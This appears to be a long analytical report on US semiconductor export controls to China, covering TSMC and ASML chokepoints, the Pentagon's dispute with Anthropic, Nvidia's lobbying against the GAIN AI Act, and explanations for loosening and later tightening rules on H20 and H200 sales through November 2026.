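Governments can apply pressure at a chokepoint, as Farrell and Newman argued. In May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, TSMC's second-largest customer and the source of about 14% of its 2019 revenue. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and shipped the last chips that September. It had little choice, because its factories needed American equipment and North American customers provided about 60% of its revenue.

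The pressure continued as TSMC became more important. In November 2024, after researchers found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. That month the government also finalised a grant of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's factories in Arizona. The two decisions were compatible, because restricting TSMC's Chinese sales didn't reduce American supply and the grant was meant to increase it.

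ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines made it easier to enforce controls on their export to China, since no other company could supply them. ASML had an order from a Chinese customer, but the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019 after American officials pressed it to block the sale, and ASML has never sold one of the machines to China. The United States had leverage over ASML itself because the company makes the machine's light source, a vital part, in San Diego. For some less advanced machines, China could buy from Japan's Nikon instead, so in 2023 the United States had to persuade both the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales.

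A government may also punish a supplier at home, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is an AI developer and therefore a customer of the compute suppliers, but it also supplied the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, awarded in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then applied the designation, which is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to spy on or sabotage military systems.

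A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September 2026 to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

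The Pentagon could risk its fight with Anthropic more easily than one with TSMC, because it had given OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts of the same size and could turn to their models. No other foundry could have taken over most of TSMC's advanced production.

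## How have chip and cloud firms lobbied on export controls, and what did they win?

Nvidia's clearest win in Congress came in December 2025, when lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their best AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. In the same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Nvidia wanted both outcomes but spent little on lobbying compared with other large companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which reportedly supported the act, spent several times as much.

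### What the companies report spending

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter roughly how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which parts of government they contacted. Nvidia spent little until 2025. According to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, it spent $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025. Its total since December 2022 was $6.19 million, so it spent about $600,000 in the 13 months before 2024. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.25 million for the second, each about twice what Nvidia spent in all of 2024.

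The big cloud companies already spent heavily on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the 2025 totals at $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. Issue One reports higher figures for Alphabet ($16.62 million, up nearly 12% on 2024) and Microsoft ($10.1 million, down 2%). Such counts can differ if a company and the lobbying firm it hires both report the same money, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains.

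AMD was lobbying long before its recent disputes over China. Legis1 puts its total spending since 2003 at about $34.8 million. AMD's spending rose from $1.1 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.5 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) spends less on lobbying. It reported $500,000 for the first quarter of 2025 (SIA, 2025) and $450,000 for the first quarter of 2026 (SIA, 2026).

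The table gives the 2025 figures per quarter. For comparison, it includes PhRMA, the drugmakers' association, which spent nearly $29.7 million in nine months, according to Sludge's *Lobbying Hits Record Highs Under Trump* (2025).

| Organisation | Reported lobbying per quarter | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PhRMA | $9.9 million | average, January–September |
| Amazon | $4.5 million | average, full year |
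| Alphabet | $3.3–4.2 million | average, full year |
| Microsoft | $2.3–2.5 million | average, full year |
| AMD | $1.1–1.5 million | second and third quarters |
| Nvidia | $1.2 million | average, full year |
| SIA | $0.5 million | first quarter |

Whole industries spend far more on lobbying than Nvidia does. The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reports that drug and health-product companies spent $105.4 million in the second quarter of 2025, 38% more than the electronics industry, which came second. The eight largest American defence contractors spent $19.68 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 16 times as much as Nvidia. Nvidia accounted for just under 0.1% of all federal lobbying spending in 2025, which Bloomberg Government puts at about $5.3 billion.

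These totals are a poor guide to effort on any one issue. As KNSI notes, the reports do not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent lobbying on it. Amazon's $17.89 million also paid for work on other subjects. The totals are also incomplete. According to a shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, Nvidia lists four trade associations it supports but does not disclose how much of its payments to them goes to lobbying.

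### Access to the president and the Commerce Department

Jensen Huang could make his case to the president in person. In early April 2025 he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, according to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). The short-lived reprieve for the H20 followed.

Huang had more success later. He met Trump shortly before the July decision to license the H20. On 3 December 2025 he discussed export controls with Trump again, according to a Reuters source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. He also met members of Congress that day, including Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to NOTUS. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. In September 2026 Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for China's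 president, Xi Jinping. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table during the visit.

A chief executive who meets the president regularly will have met him shortly before many decisions, so the dates alone are weak evidence that Huang influenced them. They do show that he could make his case to Trump when decisions were near, which few lobbyists can do. Huang also tried to please Trump. At Nvidia's 2025 conference in Washington, he said he had come to inform Trump and "to be in service of the president", according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence.

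Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). The article also reports that he helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China.

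The $10.5 million CBS figure is hard to match with the public filings. At $450,000–500,000 a quarter, the SIA would need more than five years to spend that much, and its filings also cover taxes, immigration and chemicals policy. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) includes the $4.97 million Nvidia's own team reported for 2025 in its comparison, which still leaves $3.7 million unexplained. The CBS figure may cover several years, or include spending that nobody had to disclose. It should not be read as one year's association budget, or added to Nvidia's own total.

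In sworn testimony to congressional investigators on 2 December 2026, Teter discussed Nvidia's efforts to negotiate export conditions with federal officials (Gooding 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Companies applying for a licence normally discuss the terms with the agency, but the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, objected that Nvidia had also helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips. If so, Nvidia was helping to shape the safeguards on its own sales from both the seller's and the buyers' side. Hacker and Pierson expect lobbying to matter most at this stage, when the details of policy are settled.

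Nvidia named five lobbyists in its filing for the first quarter of 2026, four of whom had worked in government. One of the four, Zachary Isakowitz, had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who favours strong controls on AI chips, and was lobbying for the SIA in early 2025. The list does not include Huang or Teter. The law generally requires a company to name only people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying.

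Nvidia also attacked its critics in public. In autumn 2025 it portrayed proposed limits on chip sales as the work of "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The label comes from arguments about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members work on the dangers of AI. It fit poorly here because the limits came from Jim Banks, a conservative Republican senator from Indiana, who defended them on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First" measure. Nvidia's campaign shocked Republicans who supported Banks, and the Senate adopted his proposal anyway.

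### The GAIN AI Act

That proposal was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Banks first introduced it as a separate bill, then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which often carries other measures into law because Congress treats it as essential. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, backed the measure, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

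The act would have required chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD to give American customers the first chance to buy their powerful AI chips. Law firms wrote in September 2025 that this duty applied before any sale abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes a narrower duty, which applied before sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The difference matters to cloud companies because a rule on all foreign sales could have delayed chip deliveries to their data centres in Europe or Asia.

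Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Nvidia can make 100,000 of a certain chip in a quarter, and that American customers want 90,000 and Chinese customers 30,000. Without the act, Nvidia might send 25,000 to China to keep its customers there, leaving 75,000 for Americans. With the act, Americans could take all 90,000 and China would get 10,000. If Nvidia could make 120,000, it could fill every order and the act would change nothing. The act would therefore limit exports mainly when chips were scarce.

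The House passed its defence bill first, on 10 September 2025, by 231 votes to 196, without the GAIN AI Act or two other chip measures, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Later that month David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop the act from the Senate's defence bill. The administration was concerned that the act would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

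The Senate kept the act anyway, passing it in October as part of its defence bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). That margin overstates support for the act, since some senators would have backed the defence bill even without the chip limits.

The two chambers then had to agree on a common text, which helped opponents because negotiators could leave the act out without any member of Congress having to vote against it. Nvidia and the SIA both opposed the act. Nvidia argued that it would make American companies less competitive and that there was no evidence American buyers had to wait for high-end chips. On 3 December Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had kept the act out of the bill, and called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*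 (2025) reported that negotiators were still expected to include a separate bill restricting American investment in Chinese technology.

The White House had opposed the act since September at the latest, and the House had never adopted it, so it would be wrong to credit the outcome to Huang's meetings on 3 December. Nvidia's lobbying may have helped persuade the White House to oppose the act, but the administration also had its own export strategy to protect, and either could explain its opposition.

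In January 2026, BIS adopted a weaker version of the idea, requiring that H200 sales to China not delay American orders. Nvidia thus accepted much the same principle six weeks after defeating the act. But BIS can change this requirement without Congress, which it could not have done with the act.

### Why would a buyer of chips want the act?

Microsoft's support for the act is better documented than Amazon's. Nextgov/FCW lists Microsoft among the supporters, and a Bloomberg story republished by Transport Topics, *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, names both companies and calls the outcome a loss for them. That story is the only source for Amazon's support. The companies' lobbying disclosures do not record positions, so they could not confirm whether either company supported the act.

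Both companies could support the act as a security measure and also gain commercially from it. They are among Nvidia's largest customers, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese cloud companies in the queue for its chips. It would also have reduced competition for scarce chips, which tends to lower prices or at least shorten delays. Neither company loses revenue when Nvidia loses a sale in China, and Amazon makes a competing chip.

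Nvidia's argument that American customers faced no shortage was true in one sense. In autumn 2025 the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, while American companies could buy far better ones. But different chip models can require the same factory capacity, which was then scarce. If American buyers could get every chip they wanted, the act would have blocked few sales, and Nvidia would have had little reason to fight it so hard. Nvidia's best answer would be that the act might cause trouble even without a shortage, because Chinese customers might not trust a supplier that had to serve others first, and an American company could place orders mainly to delay a competitor's.

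The dispute gave officials the kind of mixed signal that Hacker and Pierson describe. Nobody could credibly tell Congress that the AI industry as a whole would invest less if the act passed. This should have weakened Nvidia's structural power and left more room for persuasion. Amazon and Microsoft together reported more than five times Nvidia's lobbying spending in 2025, but the White House sided with Nvidia.

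Chip and cloud companies disagreed on some export rules but not all. AMD had much the same interest as Nvidia in selling to China. Cloud companies also want to export, since they build data centres abroad. That gave them a reason to dislike the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most countries. The GAIN AI Act suited them better because it would mainly have limited their Chinese rivals.

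### The lobby for stricter controls

Anthropic lobbied on the other side, having long argued for strict controls on safety and security grounds. Its quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, when the subjects it lobbied on included BIS export controls and the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in strict controls, because it competes with Chinese developers that need Nvidia's chips.

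Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, rarely vote together, but they jointly questioned Nvidia about its plans for a research centre in Shanghai. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called the arrangement for Nvidia to share its Chinese revenue with the US government a "dangerous misuse" of export controls, Legis1 reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, supported the GAIN AI Act.

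This coalition lost in December 2025 but stayed together. Lawmakers were already working on another bill, the SAFE Act, to write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. The SIA's filing for early 2026 still lists the GAIN AI Act among eight chip bills. In July 2026, Senate leaders put three chip measures into the defence bill for fiscal 2027 despite significant opposition from the tech industry, according to an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

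### How much did the money buy?

Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, around 10,000 times what Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Lobbying may therefore be a great bargain. Nvidia spent about $4.3 million more on it in 2025 than in 2024. In August 2025, the company thought it could sell at least $2 billion of H20s in a single quarter. If half of that had been profit, raising the chance of those sales by half a percentage point would have more than covered the extra lobbying.

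If another million dollars reliably bought more influence, Nvidia should have spent far more on lobbying than it did. Lack of money probably didn't limit its influence. Once a firm has a competent lobbying team, its success depends on whether a senior official will listen and already half agrees, and more spending can't buy either. Lobbying reports also leave out the value of Huang's time with the president and of the investment that Nvidia promised in April 2025.

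Issue One nevertheless concludes that the spending by large technology companies in 2025 "paid off". The timing fits that conclusion, but it also fits the reverse, that companies spent more because government decisions gave them more to lose. Nvidia's in-house lobbying record dates from 31 March 2025, nine days before the H20 restriction, when the industry already expected one. According to Quiver Quantitative, Nvidia spent $1.44 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Congress decided on the GAIN AI Act, about 25% more than its average for the first three quarters. Many other companies also increased their lobbying that year because of tariffs, and the number of lobbying filings on trade rose by 42% across all industries.

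Comparing companies also suggests that spending more on lobbying did not reliably bring better results. Amazon and Microsoft outspent Nvidia and lost on the GAIN AI Act. AMD spent about as much as Nvidia, sold far fewer AI chips and got the same export decisions. In this fight, only Nvidia had a chief executive whose commercial argument matched what the White House already wanted to do. His access was most useful while their aims matched, and it had not prevented the April restrictions on the H20, when officials wanted something else.

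## What else could explain the loosening?

Nvidia wanted all three main decisions that loosened the controls: dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, licensing the H20 in July and allowing the H200 in December. Others wanted them too, for their own reasons. China could pressure the United States by withholding rare earths, allied governments disliked the Diffusion Rule, and some of President Trump's advisers thought selling more American chips abroad was good strategy. Supplier power explains the H20 decision best and the end of the Diffusion Rule worst.

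One way to tell the explanations apart is to compare what each predicts about a decision's timing, its terms and whom the president consulted.

### China's hold over rare earths

Rare earths are metals that go into strong magnets, which carmakers and weapons makers need. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, put China's share of rare earths and magnets at about 90%. In April 2025, as the United States and China raised tariffs on each other, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The two governments agreed a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva in May, but China was slow to issue licences and American manufacturers began to shut down operations, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*.

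To gain leverage of its own, the United States restricted exports to China of chip design software, aircraft parts and other goods in late May. After talks in London in June, both sides backed down, and by early July Chinese companies could again buy design software, ethane and aircraft engines, according to China Daily's *MOC* (2025). Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* calls it a "seismic change" that the United States was openly negotiating over controls it had justified on security grounds.

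In October 2025 China greatly widened its rare-earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a broader truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the new controls and its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said a further extension depended largely on getting rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need" (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

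If this leverage explains a decision to loosen chip controls, the decision should come during or soon after trade talks, China should give something in return, and trade negotiators should play a central part. The removal of the design-software controls fits all three predictions. The controls lasted about six weeks, and both governments treated their removal as part of the London deal.

### The plan to export American AI

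Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Biden administration's policy as "freeze-in-place". The United States kept a tight limit on the chips China could buy while American chips improved, so the gap between the two should have grown every year. The alternative is a "sliding scale", under which the United States lets China buy better chips as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can keep competing for Chinese customers.

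David Sacks was the administration's best-known supporter of selling more chips. He called himself a "China hawk" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei but should not sell China its best chips. Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

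In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan made exporting this technology to friendly countries official policy. But the plan also aimed to stop adversaries from using American innovations, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. Dropping the Diffusion Rule follows naturally from the plan. Selling to China fits the plan only if we also assume that dependence on American chips would hold China back more than the chips would help it. Lutnick's remark hurt the strategy by angering Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20.

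Rhodium Group argues that if the United States allows exports of better chips to China whenever Huawei improves, the Chinese government has an extra reason to support Huawei, because each advance also gives Chinese companies access to better American chips.

Some supporters of looser rules also thought that the existing controls had failed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly competitive with leading American ones. Phenomenal World argues that this reflected badly on the controls whether Chinese developers had managed without the best American chips or had obtained them illegally. Rhodium Group thinks it was too early to declare failure, since the United States had left large gaps in the controls. Huawei, for example, had used two little-known Chinese design firms to get chips made at TSMC.

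DeepSeek's success could also justify stricter controls. Some analysts concluded that the United States should restrict the H20, because it was well suited to running models like R1 for large numbers of users. The administration did so in April 2025. A belief that the controls were not working therefore does not predict whether policy will loosen or tighten.

### Dropping the Diffusion Rule

On 13 May, BIS said that the Diffusion Rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The diplomatic complaint was real, since the rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier and the European Commission objected as soon as it came out.

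If allied objections had been decisive, though, BIS could have moved the allies into the top tier and kept the limits for everyone else. Instead, it dropped the limits for the whole middle tier, including countries that aren't U.S. allies.

Critics of the rule's design said it was too broad and would leave a gap in the market for foreign competitors. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* suggests that BIS accepted this criticism. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But BIS never issued the replacement it promised. A government that objected only to the rule's design would normally have written a better one, so BIS seems to have objected to worldwide limits as such, which fits the strategy of exporting American AI.

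The decision also suited Trump's preference for individual deals. Without a general rule, he could negotiate chip sales country by country, as he did in the Gulf that month.

Chinese leverage explains almost none of this loosening, even though BIS acted two days after the Geneva talks. The law firm Steptoe notes that the older controls on China stayed in force. The day it acted, BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, and China later protested the warning. Revenue does not explain the change, because no one paid for it.

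The remaining explanation is pressure from the suppliers. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule, and Kharon observes that BIS's reasons matched the industry's. BIS also acted two days before companies had to comply, when pressure from them should have been greatest. But foreign governments made some of the same complaints, and the new administration had little attachment to a rule its predecessor had issued in its last days. There is no sign that Trump's officials ever supported the rule, so Nvidia did not have to change their minds.

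### Licensing the H20

The administration did change its mind about the H20, in about three months. On 9 June, with American factories still short of magnets, Hassett said the United States would ease some chip controls in return for rare earths. He excluded "very, very high end Nvidia stuff" such as the H20 (Export Compliance Daily, *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls*, 2025). Two days later, Bessent told senators "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" and pointed to the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was being tough (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*, 2025).

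Jensen Huang met Trump on 10 July, and Nvidia announced on 14 July that it would get licences. The New York Times reported that Trump had decided by the end of the hour-long meeting. Officials then gave a new explanation based on trade negotiations. Lutnick said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", and Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, collected these statements in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They noted that Kessler had testified under oath in June that he had not approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks.

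China's commerce ministry contradicted Lutnick. On 18 July it said that the United States had lifted the restrictions covered by the London talks earlier that month, and had then "taken the initiative" to allow H20 exports, as translated in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025).

All of these people had reasons to distort their accounts. A trade for magnets sounds better than a favour to Nvidia, while a Chinese official who admits receiving a concession may have to offer something for it. In June Bessent was answering a senator who plainly opposed such a trade. But the order of events supports the Chinese version. The United States refused to trade the H20 when it most needed rare earths, and released it after the rest of the bargain was complete. Leverage may still have helped indirectly, since officials who had just watched factories close had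 good reason to remove a source of friction when doing so was easy.

Revenue cannot explain the decision, because the government did not agree on its 15% share until August. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Gordon, called the payment an add-on.

The strategy of selling American technology fits better, but officials applied it to China rather suddenly. In March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its AI plans, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. In May BIS warned against letting American chips train or run Chinese models. By 15 July Sacks was calling the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*), and Lutnick was making Nvidia's case for selling it. Between May and July, Huang travelled with Trump, testified before Congress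 and courted White House officials who quietly favoured global business, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Some of these officials probably already agreed with him, but their view became policy only after his campaign.

Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that "political whim and personalist politics" now decided what the United States banned. Her explanation would predict a quick decision after a private meeting. But it hardly conflicts with an explanation based on supplier power, because if a president makes policy in meetings, the executives who can get meetings gain influence.

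### Allowing the H200

Before the H200 decision, Huang had tried and failed to get approval to sell a better chip, a Blackwell, in China. The Busan summit in October 2025 looked like a good opportunity because China had just widened its rare-earth controls and the United States was preparing other concessions in return for magnets. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security, and Greer and Lutnick also objected. Trump did not raise the sales with Xi, according to the Wall Street Journal account carried by Magzter. Huang's access to Trump and China's leverage together could not overcome almost united opposition from the president's advisers.

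Less than six weeks later, Trump allowed the H200. This time he deliberated for weeks. S&P Global reported that Lutnick said publicly on 24 November that Trump was considering the sales, so the idea was well advanced before Huang met Trump on 3 December. Officials considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). They chose the H200 as a compromise. According to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*, aides said it would preserve a lead of about 18 months for American buyers. A compromise that preserves such a lead is much what the sliding-scale strategy would predict.

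Bloomberg's source said Trump had concluded that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Tom's Hardware reported that officials also believed Huawei could make a few million of its 910C processors in 2026. Earlier in 2025, an internal government estimate had put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 AI chips. Somala and Bye later estimated 1.5 million for 2026. The officials' figure made Nvidia's argument look much stronger. If Nvidia supplied that figure, it had more influence than its meetings suggest, but there is no public evidence that it did.

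Trump told Xi about the decision and said that Xi "responded positively". This could mean that the decision was a concession to China, meant to protect a truce that was then barely a month old. But China announced nothing in return and showed little interest in the chips. Within days Sacks was complaining "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In November 2026 H200s were still piling up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

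A desire for revenue fits the timing this time, since Trump announced the government's 25% share together with the sales. But that share came to only about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the autumn quarter of 2026, or around 0.05% of what the government collects in a quarter. The payment probably did more to help defend the decision than to motivate it.

Trump also said the policy would "support American Jobs" and "strengthen U.S. Manufacturing" (Boak 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). Of everything officials said about the three decisions, this is closest to the reasoning that structural power predicts. It is still weak evidence, because presidents say this about most policies and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

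The terms show some sign of Huang's influence. On 3 December he told reporters that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China" because Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips, according to Fortune (2025). Trump then approved an older chip at full strength instead of a weakened Blackwell. But Huang also wanted to sell the most competitive chips he could, and he did not get permission to sell Blackwell.

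### Why one cause is not enough

The table shows how well each explanation fits the timing, terms and consultation behind each decision.

| Explanation | Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | H20, July 2025 | H200, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pressure | Weak: others made the same complaints | Strong: the reversal followed Huang's campaign and meeting | Moderate: a full-strength chip, but not Blackwell |
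| Rare earths and the truce | Very weak: China gained nothing | Moderate: officials claimed a trade, but the dates fit badly | Moderate: the truce was new, but China gave nothing visible |
| Trump's deal-making | Moderate: it cleared the way for country deals | Strong: a quick, personal decision | Moderate: a price, but weeks of deliberation |
| Exporting American AI | Strong | Moderate: officials had not applied it to China before | Strong: Sacks backed the sales |
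| Allied objections | Moderate: BIS cited them, but went further than allies needed | None | None |
| Revenue | None | None: the 15% share came later | Weak: the sums were small |
| Bad or failing controls | Strong | Moderate: Bessent said Huawei had an equivalent chip | Strong: officials cited Huawei's progress |

Several of these causes may have been necessary. Suppose the H20 ban would have stayed if there had been no advisers who favoured sales, no trade talks that a continued ban might upset, or no chief executive who could get the president to deal with the matter. It would then make no sense to ask what percentage of the decision was due to Nvidia, just as you can't say what percentage of a fire was due to the oxygen.

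Comparing cases is more useful. Huang had access to Trump in April and October 2025, when most officials wanted restrictions, and he lost both times. He won in July and December, when influential officials wanted sales. Support inside the administration therefore looks necessary. Chinese leverage was not sufficient, since China did not get Blackwell chips in October 2025. It also did not stop the United States from tightening its rules in November 2026, and China still extended its pause on the gallium ban afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

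It is harder to establish whether Nvidia's pressure was necessary. Nvidia argued for looser rules throughout, so no similar decision on AI chips shows what officials would have done without that pressure. The design-software case shows only that trade talks alone can sometimes loosen a control.

Nvidia could still help officials who already agreed with it. Sacks already believed that American companies should compete with Huawei, but he had to persuade other officials, and Nvidia could supply technical claims, a famous advocate and a specific chip to approve. Such help can determine which of several acceptable options the president chooses, and how soon.

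Without Nvidia's pressure, there is perhaps a 70% chance that the H20 would have stayed blocked beyond the summer of 2025, a chance closer to even that Trump would have refused or delayed the H200 sales, and perhaps a 10–15% chance that the Diffusion Rule would have survived. These are rough judgements. The H20 estimate relies heavily on one newspaper's account of a private meeting, and records of the talks with China could change it considerably.

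Even the H20 case is better evidence of instrumental power than of structural power. Huang got his way through meetings and persuasion, and no official said Nvidia would invest less if it lost the Chinese market. Nvidia's market position still mattered, because Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" depended on a product they would find hard to give up.

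## Why did the United States tighten controls again in late 2026?

Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia gave officials an occasion to tighten the controls, but they had probably started preparing some of the new restrictions earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a 132-page rule three days after he resigned, which is very little time to write one. The rule most heavily restricts foreign cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers. American cloud companies keep much of their freedom to build abroad, and chip designers got the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

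### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips to rent out. It took its present name in March 2023 as it expanded into AI computing, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

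Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. It put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Yet Huang and Nvidia long maintained in public that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's most advanced chips into China, and Huang first publicly acknowledged the smuggling at the hearing.

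When the administration agreed to license the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December, Nvidia had already stopped selling to one customer that investigators suspected. Nvidia may have told officials about its concerns in private, and the government had its own investigation. But Nvidia's public assurances now look unreliable. That is a serious problem for the company because its influence depends partly on knowing more about its products and customers than officials do.

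Some of this was already public when President Trump allowed the H200 sales in December 2025. The New York Times had reported in October that federal investigators were examining Megaspeed and that Huang had socialised with one of its executives.

In November 2026 the smuggling story also became one about espionage. US officials say that the executive, who no longer works for Megaspeed, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang had not disclosed a personal relationship with her. Her contact with the agency does not prove that she worked for it or obtained any favour from Nvidia. The relationship matters for export policy because Huang was the industry's leading advocate of sales to China while her company was under investigation for breaking the limits on those sales.

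### From resignation to reinstatement

In early November, Nvidia's board began investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. It met on 11 November to consider removing him, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down in big blow to AI boom* (2026), and he resigned the next day. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and board member Harvey Jones became the company's first chair.

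| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 15 November | BIS announces the remote-access rule |
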